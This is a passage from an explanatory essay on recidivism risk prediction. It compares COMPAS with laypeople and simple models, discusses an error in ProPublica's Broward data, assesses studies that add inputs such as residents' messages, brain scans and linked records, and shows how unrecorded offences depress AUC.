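Dressel and Farid then trained their own models on the Broward file. A logistic regression with the seven inputs was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS on the same file, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. When they cut the inputs to two, age and total number of prior convictions, accuracy stayed at about 67%. A more flexible, nonlinear model did no better with the seven inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin reached a similar conclusion with a model of just three rules.

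The regressions with seven and two inputs used the same method and the same people, so comparing them is a real removal test. Sex, the current charge and the juvenile record added almost nothing to yes-or-no accuracy in a model that already used age and prior convictions. Dressel and Farid also concluded, much more broadly, that a model with two inputs was nearly equivalent to COMPAS "with its 137 features". Dressel said that courts' entire use of such instruments "should be called into question".

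#### Does the COMPAS risk score use 137 inputs?

The company rejects that number. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the journal that published the study, says the risk score has only six inputs. It says the other questionnaire items concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not affect the score. Northpointe's guide similarly lists five components for the violence scale. Outsiders can't check the count because the formula is secret, and some researchers still give a much higher one. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* says the instrument uses "up to 137 variables". A component such as history of violence may also combine several answers, so six inputs could mean more than six questions.

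If Equivant is right, the experiment compared models with two and seven inputs against one with six, most of them probably about age and criminal record. A tie would then be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show that the remaining 131 or so items are redundant, because the score never used them. Holsinger and colleagues make this point about changeable circumstances such as employment, family relations and drug use. COMPAS collects a lot of information about them but uses little of it to calculate risk, so its accuracy can't show how much they would improve its predictions. Four of the eight researchers work for the Administrative Office, which runs the PCRA, so they have an interest in defending risk assessment, though they have no ties to COMPAS.

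Training one method on the six inputs and again on all 137, then testing both versions on the same held-out people, would settle the question. The public Broward file has the COMPAS scores but not the questionnaire answers, so only Equivant or an agency that holds the answers could run this test. It might show little or no improvement from the extra inputs even if some of the needs items carry information. *The Age of Secrecy* warns that questionnaires filled in by hand contain typing errors and gaps, and more items mean more chances for mistakes.

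Equivant's reply also weakens the case for its own product, because if six inputs are enough for the risk score, an agency that wants only that score has no reason to ask 137 questions.

The company also objected that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested the two-input model on the same people, which would exaggerate its accuracy. A model with only two inputs can overfit very little when it is fitted to thousands of defendants, and later tests on held-out defendants found similar accuracy for models with five and seven inputs. But all of these models were trained on Broward County cases and COMPAS was not, so the two-input model might be less accurate elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that models lost accuracy when moved between Florida and Kentucky.

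### A fault in the public file

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found this dataset in 81 of the algorithmic fairness articles they surveyed, second only to a set of census records. Papers reporting that simple models match COMPAS are therefore often repeated analyses of the same 7,214 people.

The file also contains an error, which Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found by plotting the dates of defendants' COMPAS assessments. ProPublica collected arrest records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they were assessed before April 2014. It applied this cutoff to people who had not reoffended but kept 998 reoffenders who were assessed later. The file therefore has 3,471 reoffenders instead of 2,473. Removing the extra 998 lowers the two-year base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

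The error rates of the forecasts hardly change. The false positive rate can't change at all, since it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate and the accuracy barely moved either. Other measures change a lot. Bansak gives the crowd's false positive rate as 32.3% and its false negative rate as 33.8%. Applying these to both base rates gives:

| | Published file | Corrected file |
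|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy with the crowd's error rates | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 63% | 54% |

The crowd's accuracy is the same, but its lead over always predicting that nobody will reoffend shrinks from 12 percentage points to 3. A model trained on the corrected file would predict reoffending less often and might widen the gap again. The tie between laypeople and COMPAS still holds, because both made forecasts for the same defendants. But the error makes 67% less impressive than it first appeared, and it means that risks estimated from the file are too high for Broward County.

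### Comparing probabilities

Courts and probation services usually use risk scores to sort people into several levels, so a yes-or-no comparison leaves out much of what an instrument does. Bansak therefore reanalysed the experiment using the share of the 20 participants who answered "yes" as the crowd's predicted probability. He compared this with a logistic regression and boosted trees, both using the same seven inputs. The ranges below cover 95% of the results when he retrained the models 1,000 times on resampled data and tested them on the same 1,000 defendants.

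| Forecast | Accuracy | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of 20 | 67.0% | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Logistic regression | 67.2–69.4% | 0.735–0.742 | 0.209–0.211 |
| Boosted trees | 67.2–69.7% | 0.730–0.748 | 0.203–0.210 |

The models were only slightly more accurate than the crowd, but their Brier scores were much better. About 48% of these 1,000 defendants reoffended, so predicting the base rate for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.25. The crowd's score was 4% better than that, and the logistic regression's was about 16% better.

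Part of this gap comes from the way Bansak turned votes into probabilities. If 20 participants each put a defendant's risk at 60%, they will all answer "yes", and the crowd's forecast becomes 100%. Bansak found that the crowd's forecasts were too extreme, and he acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never presented the vote shares as probabilities. The AUC is a fairer comparison because it depends only on how the forecasts rank defendants, and the models' AUC was about 0.03 higher than the crowd's.

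That lead is less certain than it looks in the table. When Bansak drew a different 1,000 defendants for each test, the AUC ranges widened to 0.694–0.751 for the regression and 0.705–0.764 for the trees, and the crowd's 0.709 fell inside both. But much of the extra width comes from which defendants were drawn, and the fixed test set removes that variation because everyone forecasts for the same people. The models probably did rank defendants slightly better than the crowd. Boosted trees had no clear advantage over the regression in AUC, which is consistent with the small learning error in the Georgia competition.

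### Would laypeople do as well under other conditions?

Unlike judges, Dressel and Farid's participants read descriptions containing only facts known to predict reoffending, and they found out after every answer whether they were right. Holsinger and colleagues argued that this amounted to training, and that without it the forecasts would probably have been much less accurate. They also suspected, without evidence, that participants might have looked up the best predictors of crime online to win the bonus.

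Lin and colleagues tested the effect of these conditions in 2020. They recruited 645 people through the same website and collected 32,250 forecasts. Participants gave a probability on a 30-point scale instead of a yes or no, and their bonuses depended on their Brier scores. The researchers randomly decided who would receive feedback. They repeated the experiment on four sets of cases, two of them from agencies that used the LSI-R.

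| Cases | People | Recorded outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County, any crime | 1,000 | New arrest | 48% |
| Broward County, violent crime | 1,000 | New arrest for violence | 11% |
| LSI-R, midwestern state | 311 | New arrest | 29% |
| LSI-R, southwestern state | 1,954 | Return to custody | 9% |

The first row shows a repeat of the original experiment, which gave nearly the same result. Participants who received feedback were right 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression using the same five inputs. Participants without feedback were right 62% of the time, so the training from feedback that Holsinger and colleagues worried about made little difference here.

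Feedback made a large difference for violent crime. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and only 60% without it, compared with 89% for COMPAS, the regression and always answering "no". Only 11% of defendants reoffended, so participants without feedback must have wrongly predicted a violent arrest for at least 29% of defendants. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told participants the base rate, but only those who saw the outcomes learned to say "no" more often.

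Participants were also less accurate than the LSI-R and the regression on both LSI-R datasets. Laypeople therefore matched the instruments in one of the four datasets, the one Dressel and Farid used, where about half of the people reoffended. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new findings.

Neither experiment tested judges, whose files also contain irrelevant and misleading information. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 41 studies in which statistical methods predicted a range of outcomes more reliably than people did. They suggest that courts could give judges regular feedback on their past forecasts. They expect this to correct a tendency to overestimate risk, but think that improving how judges rank people by risk could be harder.

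### What ten extra inputs added

The LSI-R datasets contained more facts about each person than the Broward file, so they allowed a test of removing inputs that the Broward file did not. Lin and colleagues describe this test as a comparison of five inputs with fifteen. But the LSI-R records had no current charge, so the short descriptions gave age, sex and the number of past arrests. The long descriptions gave age, sex and a sentence on each of the ten areas that the LSI-R covers, such as "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work".

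The extra facts barely changed yes-or-no accuracy for either the participants or the regression, but they raised the regression's AUC. To see how both can happen, suppose 9% of 1,000 people reoffend, and a short list of inputs divides them into 500 with a 6% risk and 500 with a 12% risk. The most accurate forecast is "no" for everyone, which is right 91% of the time, and the best possible AUC is 0.59. Now suppose extra inputs divide the 12% group into 250 people at 4% and 250 at 20%. The most accurate forecast is still "no" for everyone, and it is still right 91% of the time, but the best possible AUC is now 0.68.

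Yes-or-no accuracy can therefore make useful inputs look redundant, because it changes only when new information moves someone's estimated risk across 50%. The problem is worst when reoffending is rare, but it also applies in Broward County, where learning that a defendant's risk is 80% instead of 60% would not change the forecast. Dressel and Farid's case for the two-input model relies mostly on accuracy, so the five discarded inputs may have been more useful than this measure suggests.

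The longer descriptions improved the regression's rankings but hardly improved the participants'. Participants coped well with three to five strong predictors but did not combine a dozen effectively. Sharad Goel, who worked on the 2020 study, had drawn a similar lesson from the first experiment in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). He said the experiment showed only that people can compete with the instruments once someone has pointed out the right facts, not that the instruments were worthless.

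Lin and colleagues also measured ranking in a way that is easier to relate to practice. They asked what share of all reoffenders would be among the half of the group rated riskiest, for instance if a probation service could closely supervise only half of its caseload. Choosing at random would capture 50%. With the longer descriptions and no feedback, the results were:

| Who ranked the cases | 1,954 people on probation | 311 people under supervision |
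|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R | 74% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 66% |

If scores in the larger dataset follow a bell curve among both reoffenders and others, the LSI-R's 74% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 and the regression's 80% to about 0.74. Only the regression had been fitted to local cases, so some of the difference is probably learning error that local training removes.

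The smaller dataset had about 90 reoffenders, too few to support fine distinctions. The gap between 62% and 66% amounts to about four people. With 12 inputs, the regression had seven or eight reoffenders per input to learn from, which is few even for a simple model, so it may have fallen well short of the best possible use of those inputs. A bigger sample could show a larger gain from the longer list, or no gain at all.

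### How close the Broward models are to a ceiling

In Broward County, accuracy stayed between about 65% and 70% whether a model had two, five or seven inputs and whether it used plain regression or boosted trees. Together with the tests on held-out defendants, this is good evidence that the ceiling for predictions from age, sex, charge and criminal record in that file is not far above an AUC of 0.74. By the ceiling formula, an AUC of 0.74 corresponds to an average gap of 24 percentage points between the risks of two randomly chosen defendants.

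The laypeople's results add little to this evidence. If untrained people do as well as an instrument, that shows only that a simple rule can match it, and both could fall well short of the best rule. In Broward County, a regression using the same seven facts probably ranked the defendants slightly better than the laypeople did.

The LSI-R results are evidence against a broader ceiling on prediction. If age, sex and past arrests had captured everything predictable about reoffending, the ten extra areas could not have raised the regression's AUC. The gain was modest, and one of the two samples was small, but it means the short list limited the score. The ten areas came from an existing questionnaire, so the experiment did not test whether facts that no instrument collects would improve prediction.

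The identical-records test is a more direct way to check the two-input ceiling. It is impractical for most instruments but easy with only two inputs. Six age bands and six bands of prior convictions give 36 groups, with an average of about 170 people each in Barenstein's corrected file. Some groups would be much smaller, and the youngest defendants would need narrower age bands than those in the Georgia file.

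## Adding information the systems did not have

The Georgia competition and the Broward County experiments used facts that agencies already collect. The third test adds a kind of information that the usual systems lack, keeps everything else the same and measures any gain in accuracy. It is the only one of the five tests that can refute the claim of a ceiling outright.

The longer LSI-R descriptions in the 2020 experiment were a limited version of this test. Other researchers have tried less common inputs, such as brain scans and ambulance records.

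### How to test a new input

As when they remove inputs, researchers train the same method twice, with and without the new information. A fair version has six steps:

1. Fix the task. Both models need the same people, outcome and follow-up period.
2. Date every input. Keep only what staff had on file on the day of the forecast, to prevent leakage.
3. Build a strong baseline. Give the first model everything the agency already holds, including age and the full criminal record, and tune it as carefully as the second.
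4. Test on held-out people, preferably from a later period than the training cases, since an agency will use the system on future cases.
5. Put a confidence interval on the gain, not just on each AUC.
6. Repeat the test in a second place.

The fifth step matters because both AUCs are measured on the same people. Suppose the baseline scores 0.70 and the new model 0.72 on 2,000 held-out people, 800 of whom reoffend. Each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.024, which is larger than the gain. But a sample that happens to be easy to rank will raise both AUCs, so some of the error cancels when they are compared. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.005 to 0.035, and the improvement is probably real. With 200 people, the interval would be about −0.03 to 0.07, which is compatible with a useful gain or none.

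Researchers usually find this interval by bootstrapping. They resample the held-out people at random, allowing repeats, then recalculate both AUCs and record the difference. They do this a few thousand times.

### Messages between residents of a locked unit

One of the largest reported gains comes from therapeutic communities in the American Midwest. These are locked, low-security units for people with histories of crime and addiction. As part of the treatment, residents write each other short messages that praise good behaviour (affirmations) or point out broken rules (corrections). Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, analysed about 206,000 messages exchanged by 982 women and 1,649 men, who stayed for an average of about 120 days. According to state records, 22% of the women and 25%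 of the men were back in prison within three years.

The researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn each message into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. They averaged these numbers over all the messages a resident sent to get a profile of that person's language, and over the messages the resident received to get a profile of how others wrote to them. They then combined a profile with the facts recorded before entry, using a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful inputs. The researchers divided the residents into five groups and forecast each group's outcomes with a model trained on the other four.

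With only the pre-entry facts, the AUC was barely above 0.5. Adding the messages raised it by 23% to 31%, depending on the unit and the profile. Retraining a small part of BERT to forecast reincarceration directly gave a best AUC of 0.72, 35% above the baseline.

Dividing 0.72 by 1.35 gives a baseline of about 0.53, so adding the messages raised the model from barely better than chance to the range that ordinary instruments reach, but not beyond it. The same 0.72 would be a 13% gain over the LSI-R's pooled AUC of 0.64, but only a 3% gain over the 0.70 of the best entry in the Georgia competition. Percentage gains in AUC are therefore easy to misread, and it is better to report both the baseline and the new score.

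The baseline is strangely weak given that it included each resident's total LSI-R score, which usually predicts better than this. Nath and colleagues suggest that the total may leave out useful information in the separate answers, which they did not have. The residents may also have been too similar to rank. The units take people with histories of both crime and substance use, and this filtering can lower an instrument's AUC, as in the earlier bail example.

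The messages do seem to contain real information. With about 410 men returning to prison, an AUC of 0.72 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.75, far above the baseline. What nobody knows is how much they would add to a good model of criminal records. A rough calculation gives the possible range. Let z be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUC below it. If two scores follow bell curves and carry unrelated information, then

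z² (combined) = z² (first) + z² (second)

The messages' AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a z of 0.52, and the records' AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a z of 0.58. If the two sources carry independent information, the combined z is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.78, which gives a combined AUC of about 0.78. If the messages only repeated what the records already showed, the combined AUC would stay near 0.72. Only the first result would exceed the usual range, so the experiment is worth running with a stronger baseline.

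It should also fix some problems of timing. The messages accumulated during the stay, so they could inform a decision at release but not at sentencing. The baseline used facts from before entry, so part of the gain might come from having any recent information, such as a staff record of broken rules. About one resident in eight left without completing the programme. If some of them went straight to prison and the state counted this as reincarceration, messages about their misconduct would partly reveal the outcome. Dividing residents into five groups also doesn't separate earlier residents from later ones, so people in the training and test groups may have lived together and written to each other. Training on one period and testing on the next would largely remove that overlap.

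The language model is also old and small by current standards, with about 110 million parameters. A newer one might extract more information from the same messages.

### Brain scans, cognitive tests and officers' ratings

Some neuroscientists argue that questionnaires measure traits such as impulsivity only indirectly, and that brain activity would be a more direct measure. In the first study to test this, researchers scanned fewer than 100 men in New Mexico prisons while the men tried to press a button when they saw an X but not when they saw a K. The scanner measured activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in impulse control. Men with low activity in this region were about twice as likely to have a felony arrest within four years, even after the researchers accounted for other risk factors, according to the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association.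 Kent Kiehl, one of the researchers, cautioned that the method "isn't ready for prime time".

Later studies have reported larger improvements. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added electrical recordings from the scalp for 45 of the same men. *Prediction of recidivism in a long-term follow-up of forensic psychiatric patients* (Delfin, Krona and colleagues, 2019) used scans of blood flow in eight brain regions, taken when Swedish courts ordered a psychiatric investigation. *Using the biopsychosocial model for identifying subgroups of detained juveniles* tested neurobiological measures on young people in detention.

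| Study | People in the test | People who reoffended | Usual risk factors only | With brain or other biological measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steele and colleagues | 41 | 24 | 61% correct | 73% correct |
| Delfin and colleagues | 44 | 16 | AUC 0.69 | AUC 0.81 |
| Detained juveniles | 76 | 23 | 9% correct | 92% correct |

An AUC of 0.81 is above the usual range, and the comparison was fair in most respects because Delfin and colleagues kept the patients, the outcome (any new conviction over about ten years) and the type of model the same. But with 16 reoffenders, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of 0.67 to 0.95 for the 0.81 and 0.52 to 0.86 for the baseline model's 0.69. If the errors of the two models had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the gain would run from about −0.04 to 0.28. The result justifies a larger study but doesn't rule out a ceiling.

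In the study by Steele and colleagues, the gap between 61% and 73% amounts to five of the 41 men. Their best model used only the brain measures and was right about 78% of the men. Adding age, psychopathy scores, and drug and alcohol problems made it less accurate. Extra inputs can't lower the ceiling, so the drop must come from learning error or chance, and either is plausible with so few men. The 78% was also the best result from 11 models of the same type, and simpler logistic regressions on the same men had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66.

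The 92% for the detained juveniles has a different problem, which is that the baseline was very weak. The model had to sort 76 juveniles into no reoffending, non-violent reoffending and violent reoffending. Without the neurobiological measures, it forecast that all of them would reoffend and was right about only 7. A forecast that none would reoffend would have been right about 53. The 76 were also the participants whose follow-up was too short for the main analysis, and the researchers urge caution.

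Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Age of gray matters*, tried to improve on age, one of the strongest predictors. They trained a model on brain scans of 1,332 imprisoned men and boys to estimate how old a brain looks, then applied it to 93 men from the original New Mexico study, 50 of whom had a new arrest. They reasoned that a 25-year-old with an older-looking brain might be less of a risk than his birth date suggests. The forecasts improved, but the researchers had picked seven of 38 brain measures by checking which ones best separated the same 93 men by arrest. Even if none of the 38 were linked to arrest, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The researchers needed to choose the measures using one group of men and test them on another.

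Their baseline was also weak, since the men with and without a new arrest did not differ significantly in age, IQ, schooling or psychopathy scores. *The age of violence*, a study of people with psychosis, found no difference in brain age between those who had been violent and those who had not.

The best evidence on brain measures comes from a retest of the original finding in a new, larger group. Allen (2021) scanned 290 men and 248 women for a doctoral dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, and found "modest support". The measure helped to predict felony arrests among the women and violent felony arrests among the men. The leader of the original study supervised the dissertation, so the retest was not fully independent. Even so, a modest effect in 538 people is more informative than a dramatic one in 44. Yet *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental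 healthcare* cites the more dramatic accuracies of 78% and up to 82%, which come from the two smallest studies in the table.

#### Games on a tablet

Cognitive tests are much cheaper than scans. The tablet test by Haarsma and colleagues reached 0.70 among people on probation in Houston. It consists of seven games. In one, which measures risk-taking, the player inflates a balloon for points and loses them if it bursts. In another, an opponent who is really the computer steals the player's money, and the player can retaliate.

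With 126 of the 730 participants arrested again, the interval around 0.70 is about 0.65 to 0.75, so the result is within the usual range. It is unclear how much the games contributed, because the model also used age, sex and the type of the current offence. In the published counts, 8% of those on probation for drunk driving were arrested again, compared with 20% of those with drug offences and 37% of a small group with other non-violent offences. Ranking people by these rates alone gives an AUC of 0.61, although this is slightly too high because the rates come from the same people. Adding age would raise it further. A fair test would compare the full model with one that used only age, sex, offence type and past arrests.

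Follow-up varied from four months to two years, so some participants had much more time than others to be caught. The participants were also volunteers, who may differ from people ordered by a court to take the test.

#### What prison officers notice

Officers see prisoners every day, but few instruments use what they know. *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism* found that officers' ratings of outwardly disruptive behaviour predicted violent reoffending with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the LSI-R on the same prisoners. The intervals were wide (0.66 to 0.91 for the ratings and 0.58 to 0.85 for the LSI-R). For non-violent reoffending, the ratings scored 0.56, close to chance, and the LSI-R scored 0.66. The study compared the two scores but didn't combine them, so it doesn't show what the ratings would add to the LSI-R. The ratings are easy to collect and may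 cover something the questionnaire misses, so combining the two would be a sensible next experiment.

### National registers and linked public records

Brain studies collect detailed data on very few people, while government registers hold less detail on many more. OxRec, the Oxford tool mentioned earlier with an AUC of 0.76, combines criminal history with clinical and social facts. Its designers used records of 47,326 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, according to *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, a Dutch study of the tool.

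That 0.76 is just above the usual range, but OxRec did less well when it was tested in another country. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71 for reoffending within two years, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.74. The English records may be poorer, the tool may fit Sweden better, or the people leaving English prisons may be harder to rank. Whatever the reason, an agency in a third country should expect an AUC nearer 0.71 than 0.76.

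*Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* describes a related tool, OxMore, tested on 59,676 people in Sweden. At the start of a sentence it had an AUC of 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.75 for any reoffending, both at the top of the usual range. To measure how much the health and social records contributed, researchers would need to compare OxMore with a model trained on the same people using only their age, sex and criminal record.

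An AUC above 0.75 does not always require new information. Among the studies that Verrey and colleagues reviewed, a Dutch model reached 0.78 for any reconviction within four years, using sex, age, age at first conviction, type of offence and country of birth. The data covered all 159,298 people found guilty in the Netherlands in one year. Such a broad group includes many people at very low risk and some at high risk, which raises the best possible AUC even with ordinary inputs.

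Verrey and colleagues made forecasts from the Police National Computer, a database of convictions and other criminal justice events across the UK. They describe their models as better than existing tools, but those tools had forecast other outcomes in other groups of people.

#### Linking jail, health and ambulance records

Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, followed the testing procedure more closely than most studies. Johnson County, Kansas, linked records from its jail, mental health centre, health department, ambulance service and two largest police forces. For every month from January 2013 to May 2018, the researchers used only earlier information to forecast which people who had left jail in the previous three years would return within one year. In a later field trial, more than half of the highest-risk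 group went back to jail within a year.

The county could offer help to 100 people a month, so the researchers counted how many of the 100 highest-ranked people returned to jail. In the final test, 82 did, nearly five times the rate for the whole group. Ranking people by their number of jail bookings in the past year, a much simpler method that any jail could use, would have found about 73. Linking millions of records therefore identified about nine more people.

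Even that comparison favors the new records too much, because the full model was a random forest that also used age, age at first booking and charges, all of which jails already record. Some of the nine may come from those facts. The comparison needed a random forest trained only on jail data as a baseline.

The return rates fell from 46% in the top twentieth of the ranking to 2% in the bottom twentieth. If they fell smoothly in between, the ceiling formula gives an AUC of roughly 0.75, at the upper end of the usual range. Some of the predicted bookings may reflect where police patrol and whom they recognise, as well as what people did.

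#### Two decades of prison data from Argentina

Most recidivism research comes from rich countries. *Understanding and Predicting Recidivism in Latin America* (Anauati, Romero and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods, from logistic regression to boosted trees, to Argentina's prison census for 2003 to 2023. The strongest predictors were economic offences and age at incarceration. Location also helped predict reoffending, because repeat offenders are concentrated in certain prisons.

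Anauati and colleagues call the predictions "reasonably accurate" and see them as a guide for placing prisoners and assigning programmes. But a census describes people who are already in prison, and if the authorities send repeat offenders to particular prisons, a model can identify them by where they are held. That may be useful to a prison service, but it doesn't forecast what someone will do after release. The AUC of such a model, whether within the usual range or above it, is therefore weak evidence about a ceiling.

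#### Life histories as sequences

Newer methods treat a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. They could help predict reoffending because the order and timing of events may contain information that a count of past arrests loses. The closest examples so far predict other outcomes. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on criminal court records from one jurisdiction to forecast the next step in a case. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) converted the records of 6.9 million people into text, and its sequence models were better than simpler baselines at predicting who would move.

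The Dutch competition to forecast births was less encouraging. One team trained a transformer on many life histories, then adapted it to predict births. It achieved an F1 score of 0.57, the same as a team that used boosted trees and data on siblings and colleagues, and slightly below the 0.59 of the best register-based model. *Births are difficult to predict* shows that a full national register and a method designed for sequences do not guarantee a better forecast.

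Researchers could run this test for crime in Sweden, where they have already turned population registers into text and where OxMore provides a strong baseline. They would train both models on people sentenced before a certain date, test them on people sentenced later, and report the gain over OxMore's 0.75 for any reoffending.

#### A language model's general knowledge

Another attempt tested whether a language model had learned anything useful from text about crime, without giving it new facts about the defendants. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), researchers used a random forest to sort defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which defendants were more likely to reoffend. Its judgments did not improve the forecast by a statistically significant amount.

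The model's explanations showed that it relied mostly on past arrests and convictions. That is normally sensible, but in this dataset criminal history did not predict reoffending, and little else did either. General knowledge, like the area statistics in the Georgia competition, cannot distinguish two people with identical records.

### What extra information costs

None of these studies shows a gain over a strong baseline that is both clearly larger than sampling error and confirmed in a second location. An agency that wants to look for such a gain has to weigh the costs of collecting the data.

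Privacy is the most obvious concern. Johnson County's linked data covered almost 1.5 million people, including anyone who had used an ambulance or the health department. The county used it to choose whom to help among about 8,000 eligible people. Staff removed names before sharing the files, but Rodolfa and colleagues warn that someone could still identify individuals from so many details. The county used its scores to offer mental health care, but if a court used the same records to set bail, people might hesitate to call an ambulance.

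Reliability is a problem for inputs that depend on equipment or judgment. Drugs for psychosis change blood flow in the brain, so a scan may partly measure a patient's medication. Kiehl and colleagues excluded about 10% of their volunteers for reasons such as head injuries, a low IQ or a family history of psychosis, but a court could not exclude defendants in the same way. With text, a model may not read it as people do. When Nath and colleagues asked paid readers to sort messages into four themes, the readers and a language model agreed on the main theme for about 70% of residents. The researchers estimated that having people label the whole collection would cost about $300,000. The 768 numbers behind the forecasts are even harder to check, because none has a direct meaning that a resident could dispute.

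People can also change their behaviour once they know it affects their risk score. A criminal record is hard to fake, but a resident who learns that messages are scored can write more agreeable ones. Because the model also works with messages received, residents could help their friends and harm their enemies through what they write to them. Someone playing the balloon game for a judge would probably stop pumping early. Nath et al. and Haarsma et al. measured accuracy when participants had little reason to pretend, so accuracy could fall once the scores had consequences. An agency that adopts inputs like these would need to repeat the test after people have learned how the system works.

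## Checking for errors in the recorded outcome

The researchers in the previous section tested their new inputs against official records, which miss many offences. The difference between actual and recorded offending is called outcome error, and it can lower the AUC of even an ideal forecaster. The fourth test estimates how much of an apparent ceiling comes from this error.

### How often does an offence lead to an arrest?

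Most offences never lead to an arrest, because victims don't report many crimes and police don't solve many of those they hear about. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) presents a US government survey that asks people about crimes against them, including those they didn't report to the police. Police learned of 60% of the rapes and sexual assaults, robberies and aggravated assaults in the survey, and of 30% of the property crimes. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, usually by arresting someone.

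Multiplying the two rates suggests that at most about 29% of serious violent crimes and 5% of property crimes lead to an arrest. These figures are rough because they combine different years and because the survey had only half its usual sample in 2024, when its estimate of the share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73%.

Police in England and Wales recorded about 4.4 million offences with a victim in the year to March 2026. By the end of that year, 7.3% had led to a charge or summons, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). Police had closed 40.9% of the offences, and 69.4% of the thefts, without identifying a suspect.

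Police are more likely to catch a person than to solve any one crime, because many people offend more than once. If each theft carries a separate 5% risk of arrest, someone who steals once has a 5% chance of appearing in the records as a reoffender, and someone who steals ten times has a 40% chance.

Arrests can also happen without an offence. *The Great Decoupling* (Weaver and colleagues, 2019) uses two national surveys that asked Americans aged 18 to 23 about their offences and arrests. In the older group, interviewed around 1980, 52% reported at least one crime and 10% reported an arrest. In the younger group, from around 2002, 15% reported a crime and 25% an arrest. Among those who reported an arrest, 18% of the older group and 70% of the younger group reported no crimes. The 70% figure probably overstates wrongful arrests. The count of crimes excludes drug use, so someone arrested only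 for drug possession may appear to have committed no crime, and some people hide offences from interviewers.

### What missed offences do to the AUC

Suppose 600 of 1,000 people reoffend, and police arrest 300 of them and nobody else. A forecaster who knows who will reoffend gives those 600 a score of 1 and the other 400 a score of 0.

When a researcher tests these forecasts against arrests, the 300 people who were arrested all have a score of 1. Of the 700 who were not, 400 have a score of 0, and the 300 reoffenders whom police missed have a score of 1. Each arrested person therefore outranks 400 of the 700 and ties with the other 300. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (400 + 150) / 700, or 0.79. The forecasts were right about everyone's behaviour, but the researcher would conclude that they put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

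The same reasoning works for an imperfect instrument:

AUC against arrests = ½ + (A − ½)(a − b)

A is the instrument's AUC against actual reoffending, a is the share of arrested people who reoffended, and b is the share of people without an arrest who reoffended. Suppose we randomly pick one person with an arrest and one without. With probability a(1 − b), only the arrested person reoffended, and the instrument ranks that person higher with probability A. With probability (1 − a)b, only the other person reoffended, and the instrument ranks the arrested person higher with probability 1 − A. Otherwise both or neither reoffended, and the arrested person ranks higher with probability 1/2. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up gives the formula.

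In the example, a is 1, b is 300/700 and A is 1, which again gives 0.79. The table keeps the reoffending rate at 60% and varies the share of reoffenders whom police arrest.

| Share of reoffenders arrested | AUC of a perfect forecaster | AUC of an instrument that scores 0.80 against offending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.64 |

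So an instrument could rank people fairly well by their behaviour and still have an AUC in the middle of the usual range. For the surveys that Weaver and colleagues used, the formula shows that even someone with perfect knowledge of self-reported offending would have an AUC of only 0.67 against arrests in the older group and 0.60 in the younger one. Both figures are probably too low, since the surveys miss some offences.

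The formula assumes that the reoffenders police catch have the same distribution of scores as those they miss, and that people wrongly arrested have the same distribution as others who did not reoffend. The theft example shows why the first assumption is doubtful, because police are more likely to catch frequent offenders, who probably also have higher scores. If so, the AUC measured against arrests will be higher than the formula predicts, and using the formula in reverse to estimate A from a published AUC will overestimate A.

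An AUC of 0.79 is not a ceiling on predicting arrests either. A forecaster who also knew which reoffenders the police would catch could score higher, so an input can improve the AUC without containing any information about behaviour.

### Inputs that track police attention

In a hypothetical group of 200 people with two past arrests each, half live in a heavily policed area and half in a lightly policed one. Those in the heavily policed area have probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to be arrested twice. Of these 100 people, 40 reoffend, compared with 50 in the lightly policed area. Police then arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the heavily policed area and 40% in the other.

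| Area | People | Reoffend | Arrested again |
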